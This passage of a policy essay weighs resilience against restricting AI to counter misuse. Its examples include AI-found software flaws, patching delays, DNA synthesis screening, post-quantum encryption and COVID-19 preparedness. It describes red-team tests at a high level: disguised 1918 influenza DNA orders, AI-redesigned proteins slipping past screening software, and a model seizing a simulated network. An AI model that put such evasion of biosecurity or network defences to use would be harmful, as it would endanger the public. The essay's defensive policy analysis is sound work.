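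Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as the next in a long line of tools therefore fits finding flaws better than writing exploits. Farmer and Venema released a tool for finding flaws but kept their tools for writing exploits private. An openly released model as capable as Mythos would make both capabilities public.

The precedent also depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws they find. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of the Epoch review, points out that many industrial and household devices rarely receive updates, and some cannot be updated at all. A patch can even help attackers, who study it to identify the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Earlier hardening can still protect an unpatched system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* notes that Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger,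 but after thousands of scans it could not turn any of them into a remote break-in.

AI's potential to speed up attacks is more worrying. In 2025 researchers published about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical, while the US government's cybersecurity agency added only about 240 to its list of those known to be under attack. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time. Some critical flaws are surely hard to exploit or sit in software that few people use, but if time is the main limit, AI could remove it. Mosk's reassuring result would then be weak evidence about a world where attackers have similar models. In a British government test that Mosk describes, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

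Attackers can surprise defenders only with flaws the defenders have not already found. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives this as the reason to expect automated flaw-finding to favour defence eventually. When people search by hand, each side covers only a little of the code and their discoveries rarely overlap, so attackers can use almost every flaw they find. If AI lets defenders find nearly all the flaws, attackers will have very few left to use.

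As both sides get better at finding flaws, the number that attackers can use could rise before it falls. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally well but independently. If each side finds 10%, attackers find 100, of which defenders have also found about ten, leaving 90 usable. If each finds half, 250 are usable, and the number does not return to 90 until each finds 90%. In practice, two sides using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. A period in which only defenders have the model also helps them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a best guess that Mythos Preview and earlier methods found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, but that figure does not cover code nobody has reviewed.

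Defenders do not always use a free tool thoroughly. Fuzzing, for example, takes so much labour to set up that many important programs have had little of their code fuzzed, and attackers concentrate on the parts defenders have skipped. AI should help because it is easier to apply than fuzzing. Mosk also found that, after the launch of Mythos, independent researchers who had worked on the code of firms with access to it reported more flaws in other companies' software. Some of the benefit may therefore reach firms without access.

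### Why biology is different

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same analysis to biological weapons. Their point that an attacker needs more than information is a reasonable argument for downstream defence, but the history of fuzzers adds little support for it. Released hacking tools were tolerable largely because a defender who found a flaw could fix it and send the fix to every user. If someone finds a way to make a virus more contagious, defenders can't patch the human body in the same way. The nearest equivalent is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop than most patches and has to be given to people one at a time.

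Defenders in biology also lack the deeper access that software defenders have. A software company can attack a copy of its own product millions of times a day and throw the copy away. Biologists have no spare population to test, and making a dangerous virus to study it is itself dangerous. It is not very reassuring that much of the relevant information is already public. The flaws SATAN checked for were public too, and the tool was useful because it gathered scattered knowledge and explained it to people who could not have assembled it themselves.

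Biology does give defenders some advantages. Malware is free to copy, while each failed attempt at a biological weapon uses time and materials and may attract attention. These obstacles make attacks rarer but don't help once a contagious disease is spreading. In biology, the software custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready would often mean keeping it secret indefinitely.

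## How fast defences are adopted

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software of a pump that delivers drugs to hospital patients. The manufacturer has to write a fix and distribute it. Each hospital then has to install it, perhaps on hundreds of pumps that are in use day and night. Even after most hospitals have finished, a few will still be exposed because their staff missed the notice or their pumps are too old to update. A defence therefore has five steps: discovering the flaw, writing a fix, distributing it, installing it, and covering the least protected. Until a hospital installs the fix, it is no safer than before, and it may be less safe once criminals can study the published fix.

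An attacker trying to rob a particular bank needs a weakness in that bank's security, but a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can attack any hospital that is still vulnerable. If 98 of 100 hospitals install a security fix, the gang has fewer potential victims, but an attack on either of the other two could still succeed.

### Patching has slowed down

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). In the 2026 edition, attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that this method had overtaken stolen passwords for the first time in the report's nearly 20-year history.

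Defenders took longer to respond. *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, compares the new figures with the previous year's. The typical time to fully fix a critical vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had about 50% more of them to fix. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). They may have fixed many of the rest on most of their machines, but one unpatched machine can be enough for an intruder.

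Attackers can now break in within hours where they once needed months, according to *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team. When they pursue a vulnerability that quickly, an organisation that takes the typical 43 days to patch is exposed for about six weeks. This is not the attackers' average lead, because they never use most vulnerabilities.

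Verizon attributes the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, although it expects new models to make the problem worse. So defenders were falling behind before AI gave attackers much help. The security firm Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, found that defenders were working harder than ever but still falling further behind.

For example, suppose an IT department can install 100 critical patches a month, and about 100 arrive. If arrivals rise by half, the department falls behind by 50 patches a month. After a year it has 600 waiting, or six months' work. It can install the most urgent ones first, which works well while attackers use only a small share of known flaws. But AI tools that find flaws faster will lengthen the backlog unless they also help with installation.

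The people who receive reports of flaws also struggle to keep up. CIS cites curl's bug bounty and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty as programmes that closed because of their backlogs. Bug bounties pay people to find and report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of them, including for organisations outside the technology industry, but bounties will achieve little where nobody has time to fix the flaws.

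### Large firms and everyone else

A large technology company often writes the software it uses, runs it on its own servers and employs people to protect it. In Mosk's study, the firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws and fixed them as quickly as before. That result covers only discovery and a fix, the first two of the five steps, because a company can finish a patch long before its customers install it.

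A hospital has to wait for the manufacturer's patch, check that it won't disrupt treatment and find a time to install it when the equipment is free. Many schools and small local governments have no security specialist to install patches. Electricity and water companies use control equipment that they expected to last for decades, and some of it cannot be updated.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about such organisations but give no figures for how far they lag. The headline Verizon numbers don't show this lag either, because they combine organisations of every kind. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest paying for AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, at organisations that could not afford it. A hospital would then know what to fix but would still need the staff and money to fix it.

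### Twenty years of DNA screening

DNA screening is one of the main downstream defences against biological attack. Most of those involved agree that it is a good idea, but the US government has taken about two decades to require it. Commercial suppliers make synthetic DNA to whatever sequence a laboratory specifies. In 2002 researchers showed that they could make poliovirus this way, without starting from live virus. Some suppliers then began to check orders voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

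Suppliers of synthetic DNA check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews it, and the supplier checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. This expert work is expensive, and because synthetic DNA keeps getting cheaper, screening accounts for a growing share of the cost of an order.

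In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That December, a US advisory board recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from DNA suppliers that screen orders.

| Date | US government action | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Guidance on detecting dangerous stretches of 200 base pairs or more | Voluntary |
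| October 2023 | New guidance lowers the length to 50 | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Framework requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| May 2025 | Executive order withdraws the framework and asks for a new one by August | No funding requirement |
| November 2026 | New policy, with full force from October 2027 | Government verifies the screening |

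The 2024 framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, nine days before President Trump signed the order that withdrew it. Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that such reversals could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

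The replacement policy came 15 months late. The old plan would have required suppliers to screen for sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Under the new policy, that requirement takes full effect a year later.

But the new policy is stronger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes its provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening software and try to get dangerous orders past it. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count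 against their whole institution.

Privately funded laboratories are exempt, and they do part of the estimated 25% of US human pathogen research that has no federal funding. NIST's work under the policy also depends on available money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a way round the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can make a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

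Screening is uneven outside the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. This is less than 10% of suppliers but probably a much larger share of sales, since the biggest companies tend to screen and others may do so without announcing it. American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. The European Union is considering a mandatory rule with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, while British guidance remains voluntary.

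#### What tests found

In a 2024 test, Esvelt and colleagues ordered disguised pieces of DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers were willing to provide them. Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The suppliers' trade association said its members had screened correctly and called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories.

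Both sides could be right. The pieces were not identical to any regulated pathogen's DNA, so a supplier could follow the rules and still ship them. The test is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the rules than of carelessness by the suppliers.

Developers repaired another weakness much faster. In October 2025 a group that included Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some software that screens DNA orders missed them. The group helped develop a patch, and in a second test the patched software flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then tested four patched tools on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after upgrades.

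The screening software is therefore improving faster than suppliers are adopting it. Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, someone trying to buy a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier would fail 72% of the time. Screening would not stop someone who knew which suppliers did not screen, because they would order from one of those.

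For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with the new US policy, because researchers need to know which suppliers the government has approved, and a public list would help attackers identify those without approval.

Screening and patching spread under different incentives. A hospital that patches its computers protects itself, even if its neighbours do nothing. A supplier that screens mostly protects other people, loses some customers to cheaper competitors and may only send an attacker to a supplier that doesn't. Patching can spread widely through voluntary adoption, but screening needs rules that cover nearly every supplier.

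### Replacing encryption before it fails

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations that run American national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. The NSA cited the risk from quantum computing and disclosures by AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call.

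In the move to quantum-resistant encryption, defenders have been warned before the old algorithms fail. US agencies said that the recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Standards for the new encryption are already published, so most of the remaining work is installation. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, update their web services and decide what to do about equipment that can't be patched. New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Earlier in 2026, the government moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

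Even the earlier deadline leaves years of exposure. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they learned to break the encryption. Upgrades cannot protect messages that have already been copied. The article also reports an NSA warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure in future.

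The new standards may also need to be replaced. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. Anthropic described no practical way to break these two standards but said it was somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the systems that use them. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that this will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

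### Why governments are slow

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, offer a political explanation for underinvestment in resilience. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to run warning systems and get information to the organisations at risk. Over several decades, the United States has accumulated procedures and "veto points", places where one person or body can block a decision, so a policy that depends on more people has more chances to stall.

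Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can act alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such restrictions are also morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

DNA screening fits their explanation, because opposition alone cannot account for the delay. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Major suppliers have endorsed legislation. In June 2026 an unusually broad coalition, including the heads of major AI companies, called for mandatory screening, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). By November Congress had not passed a law, although both chambers had bipartisan bills before them. Mehta and Hopkins also blame staff and budget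 cuts at the health department and a Congress that enacts fewer laws than ever.

The same history shows that policy that relies on the president is easy to reverse. One president's order led to the 2024 framework, and the next president's order ended it. A future administration could revise the 2026 policy just as easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to rely on resilience, yet they say that the US government is poor at the work resilience requires. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a plan that first needs better policymaking may come too late. Toner, who also prefers resilience, concedes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the adaptation buffer could be too short, or that overhauling security at critical infrastructure providers could be extremely difficult, and that catastrophic attacks might follow.

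Supporters of resilience can reply that nonproliferation needs capable institutions too. Officials would have to judge which models were dangerous, license their developers and persuade other countries to cooperate. Toner adds that the task grows as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reach. An administration that issues a DNA policy 15 months late might well struggle with these tasks.

That reply is fair, but it answers only part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that resilience requires action from many more people than nonproliferation does. A government could begin restricting AI by dealing with a handful of companies, but protecting hospitals means reaching thousands of hospitals. Restriction is easier to start than resilience but harder to keep up. This is a reason to use it briefly while defences spread, provided that someone is installing them.

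Toner sees an advantage in how many people can contribute, since state governments, companies and individuals can all begin without waiting for the federal government. This argument works well for patching software, where one hospital's progress doesn't depend on another's. It is less convincing for DNA screening, where a few suppliers that refuse to take part can undo much of the others' work.

### Defences that need no decision

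Some defences spread quickly because the people they protect don't have to do anything. Web browsers download security updates in the background and install them when the user restarts the program, so a school with no IT staff can get a fix about as soon as a bank does. In 2024, Google's Chrome browser began using post-quantum encryption by default on desktop computers for websites that supported it, and most of its users have probably never heard of the change.

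This approach also means a government has to persuade fewer organisations. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans for post-quantum encryption. When one provider upgrades a service, it can protect thousands of customers who would have taken years to do the work themselves. The US rule for benchtop synthesisers also relies on a default, since the machine checks each job automatically.

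Defaults help less with equipment already in use. Gronvall points out that the synthesiser rule covers only new machines, while many older ones remain in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious about updates, because a drug pump can't restart in the middle of treatment and a faulty update could stop every pump at once. They will still need staff to test updates and money to replace pumps that can't receive them.

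## COVID-19 as a test of resilience

Hospitals and DNA suppliers were slow to adopt defences in ordinary times, and COVID-19 shows how institutions behave in an emergency. Experts had warned for years that a pandemic was likely, but this virus was new, and it spread around the world within weeks. Governments had to respond with the laboratories, stockpiles and health agencies they already had. A dangerous AI capability could also arrive after general warnings but with details nobody had predicted.

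### The first three months

Governments had early warning of COVID-19. Chinese officials disclosed a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January. As the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) points out in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the epidemic was spreading in China, but most did not use that time.

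South Korea was quicker with testing than the United States. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease, it gave its regulator the power to approve tests in an emergency. The regulator approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending out its own test kits at about the same time, but many laboratories found that the kits didn't work properly. US regulators waited until 29 February to let laboratories use their own tests without prior approval.

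Protective equipment ran short almost everywhere. The US national stockpile held about 42 million masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic could require in a year. Buying more was difficult because other countries wanted them too.

Italy locked down nationally on 9 March and Britain on 23 March. New Zealand recorded its first case only at the end of February. It closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March, locked down within a week and had no known active cases by early June. New Zealand had the advantages of remoteness and more time to watch other countries, but Britain is also an island and had seen what was happening in Italy.

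Experience with the original virus helped governments a little when new variants appeared. In an addendum, Krakovna thinks they generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. But she also notes that Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and that Britain and Canada imposed travel bans over Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders.

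### The cost of a month's delay

If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, which multiplies the starting number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An initial 100 cases would become 102,400. In general, if cases double every *T* days, waiting *d* days multiplies them by 2 to the power of *d*/*T*.

| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay | 30 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many cases | 25 times | 1,024 times |
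| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 64 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |

In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen cited an estimate that COVID-19 cases doubled about every seven days, in Bloomberg Opinion's *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here’s Why*. Reported cases in several Western countries then doubled about every three days, although part of that rise came from wider testing. A government that did not know the doubling time could not tell whether cases would grow 20-fold or 1,000-fold if it waited a month to act.

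Waiting also makes the eventual restrictions last longer. Suppose new cases double every three days without a lockdown and halve every ten days with one. A government that waits 30 days lets cases double ten times, and then needs ten halvings, or 100 days of lockdown, to return to where it started.

The thousandfold figure describes cases when the government acts, not the final number of deaths. People stay home without orders when they see hospitals filling up, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Early action is most valuable if a government uses the time it gains, for instance to keep people uninfected until a vaccine exists.

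### Growthers and base-raters

Cowen's column divided opinion into two camps. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were doubling and expected a crisis within months. "Base-raters" asked how often such things had happened before. SARS and Ebola had largely petered out, and the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were long past, so base-raters thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say what would prevent them. Cowen did not choose a side, though he said his concerns were rising. He noted that base-rate thinking often does better than expert opinion but had not predicted the 2008 financial crisis.

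*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, uses COVID-19 to argue against Narayanan and Kapoor. They call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. The AI Futures Project replies that people said much the same about COVID-19. Forecasting a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well outside China as inside it. But the virus was dangerous, it had already escaped containment and people were travelling everywhere, so a pandemic was the best guess, and that guess was right. Governments that waited for proof got it too late to make good use of it.

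An obvious objection is that COVID-19 is one hand-picked case and that many scares come to nothing. The AI Futures Project cites the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as an example. It responds that it does not want people to believe every alarm, only to use their best judgement under uncertainty and not to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

That answer is sound, but it doesn't settle as much as the AI Futures Project wants. In March 2020, forecasters could count cases and understood how the infection spread. They can measure how fast AI is improving, but they have no similar count of its harms to extrapolate. The base-raters also used a poor historical sample. The world had four flu pandemics between 1918 and 2009, so a base-rater who looked back a century would have expected another pandemic before long.

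A government didn't need to decide which camp was right before stocking masks. A stockpile would have been worth its cost even if there were only a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic in the next decade, so masks were a "no regret" purchase in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Measures with serious downsides are harder to justify this way, so a growther who wants to ban powerful open-weight models has to show that the danger outweighs the harm the ban would do.

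Krakovna considers what the pandemic implies for a "slow takeoff", a gradual transition to very advanced AI, usually defined as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff more reassuring than a sudden jump because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. The world had all three opportunities with COVID-19. It had dealt with SARS but did not adapt the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and as late as March 2020 commentators were dismissing COVID-19 as "just like the flu". Krakovna concludes that, unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

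Her comparison may be too pessimistic about timing. Most governments went from the first reports to drastic action in about two months, which was too slow for this virus but would be quick for a transition lasting years. However, a slow threat may never cause a sudden crisis, such as hospitals filling up, that forces governments to act. The closer parallel is the years before 2020, when most governments did not buy enough masks.

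### Vaccines and recovery

The record on vaccines is much better. Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome was published, and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. Developers had usually needed years to bring a new vaccine to market, but Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December.

They could work this fast because of earlier research. Scientists had spent decades developing messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein, into a way of delivering vaccines. Others studying MERS had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Neither group knew which virus was coming. Governments then paid for factories before the trials had finished, accepting that they would waste the money if a vaccine failed.

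At the end of 2021, rich countries were giving third doses of COVID-19 vaccines, while only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

Economies recovered faster than many people feared. American unemployment rose to almost 15% in April 2020 and fell back to 3.5% by July 2022, after Congress spent trillions of dollars supporting households and firms. The internet kept working when offices and schools suddenly moved online. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 and found that death rates also moved back towards their earlier levels from 2022.

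Supporters of resilience can fairly say that society absorbed an enormous shock and recovered, and that investment made before anyone knew the details was decisive. But WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. The vaccine programme was good, but the early response was poor, and better testing and more masks could have saved people who died before vaccines were ready.

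### Did prepared countries do better?

Researchers compare countries by excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes beyond what they would expect in normal times, because counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on how much each country tests. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* gives estimates of excess deaths from *The Economist* in which the United States and Brazil did badly, but Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India did worse relative to their populations. New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year.

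The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first in the 2021 edition with 75.9, according to *Monkeypox Outbreak in Peru*. The country's poor results in the pandemic made many people doubt the index, and early studies seemed to confirm their doubts. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, better scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. By July 2021 the correlation had reversed to −0.55, meaning that better scores went with lower death rates.

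Age and poor record-keeping explain part of the early paradox. Well-prepared countries tend to have more old people, who were more likely to die of COVID-19, and to be better at recording deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for both in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died at the same rates as Americans of the same age. A country that had 10,000 excess deaths, but would have had 5,000 at American rates, has a ratio of 2.

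Before adjusting for age, the correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was 0.11. After the adjustment it was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. After also accounting for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with an age-adjusted excess death ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. But the result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the team also worked for NTI, which helped create the index.

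Jang and colleagues found a similar link in 2020 and 2021, but it mostly disappeared when they compared rich countries only with each other and emerging economies only with each other. The index may therefore reflect wealth and stable institutions more than specific preparations. Of its six parts, only early detection and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure, were clearly linked to deaths in 2021. The study covered only 59 countries, most of them fairly well off, so it could easily have missed smaller effects within each group.

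*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covers 177 countries up to September 2021, finds no link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. It does find that countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13%. Trust is hard to build in an emergency, and governments can't stockpile it as they can medical supplies.

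These findings complicate the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*'s proposal to score countries on their readiness for AI. A high score could show that a country is rich and well run but be weak evidence that its hospitals could withstand an attack.

### Preparing for the next one

Governments' behaviour since the pandemic gives little evidence that they learned from it. In August 2025 the US health department, HHS, said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It said these vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that it would move the money to other kinds, including whole-virus vaccines. The mRNA COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection did fade, but they continued to prevent many severe cases and deaths. The department's reason also leaves out how quickly scientists could design a vaccine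 for a new virus, which mattered most in 2020.

Moderna also lost federal support for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu (ABC News, 2025). The government had awarded the company $176 million in 2024 and another $590 million early in 2025. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) cites an estimate that state and local authorities have lost $11.4 billion of their pandemic funding to cuts since the start of 2025, although some of that money would have ended with the emergency anyway.

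In July 2026, federal health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for health emergencies, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. If Congress provided the money, annual spending on the national stockpile would rise from $750 million to more than $2 billion.

International cooperation has also stalled. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after final negotiations without the United States. They postponed the most contentious part, an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries want both kinds of sharing to carry equal weight. They fear a system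 that requires them to hand over samples but doesn't guarantee them vaccines, which is reasonable after 2021.

Countries cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, more than seven years after the first reports from Wuhan, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If governments prepare this slowly for a danger that killed millions of people, it is optimistic to expect them to prepare faster for AI misuse, which has not yet caused a comparable disaster.

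### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

Coronavirus variants that escaped immunity spread through mutation and natural selection, without anyone choosing them to defeat a particular vaccine. A person using AI to attack, by contrast, can study the defences, look for the hospital with the weakest security and wait for a bad moment. The AI Futures Project cites an old joke among security specialists that a good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing a private person can do will stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The group has hostile superintelligence in mind, but a skilled human attacker with a capable model would also be harder to stop than the average criminal.

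COVID-19 was also a single outbreak. Laboratories around the world worked on the same virus, and one vaccine design could protect people in every country. Because the first waves peaked at different times, places could help one another, as California did in April 2020 when it lent 500 ventilators for use in other states. Attackers who released several pathogens, or struck many hospital networks in the same week, would leave fewer places able to help others.

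Police can arrest a person who is planning an attack, and the threat of prison may deter others, but neither measure works against a virus.

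## Reducing uncertainty through transparency, incident reporting and monitoring

Nobody has a count of AI misuse or accidental damage by AI systems that is comparable even to the COVID-19 infection counts health officials had in March 2020. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should treat better evidence as a goal in itself.

This follows from their distrust of probability estimates for catastrophe and from their view that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When California first tried to pass an AI safety law, some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who found the case for it unconvincing. Better evidence might persuade those scholars or show that they were right.

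Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on how criminals use AI, because most safety research examines what models can do. They suggest collaborations between researchers who disagree about the risks. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, which may require new laws. Officials can help researchers by telling them which evidence would affect a decision. For example, if officials say they are interested in marginal risk, researchers have a reason to compare a model with a search engine instead of testing the model alone.

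Finally, they want officials to judge every policy partly by what it would let people learn. This test does not clearly favour either resilience or nonproliferation. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can see what customers do with it.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured marginal risk directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic,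 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with an upper limit of about 2.6.

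AI did help people make progress. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. But when participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner would struggle to recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

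Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The success rate without AI was low, and most beginners who used AI also failed at the lab work, even though models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is only part of what an attacker needs.

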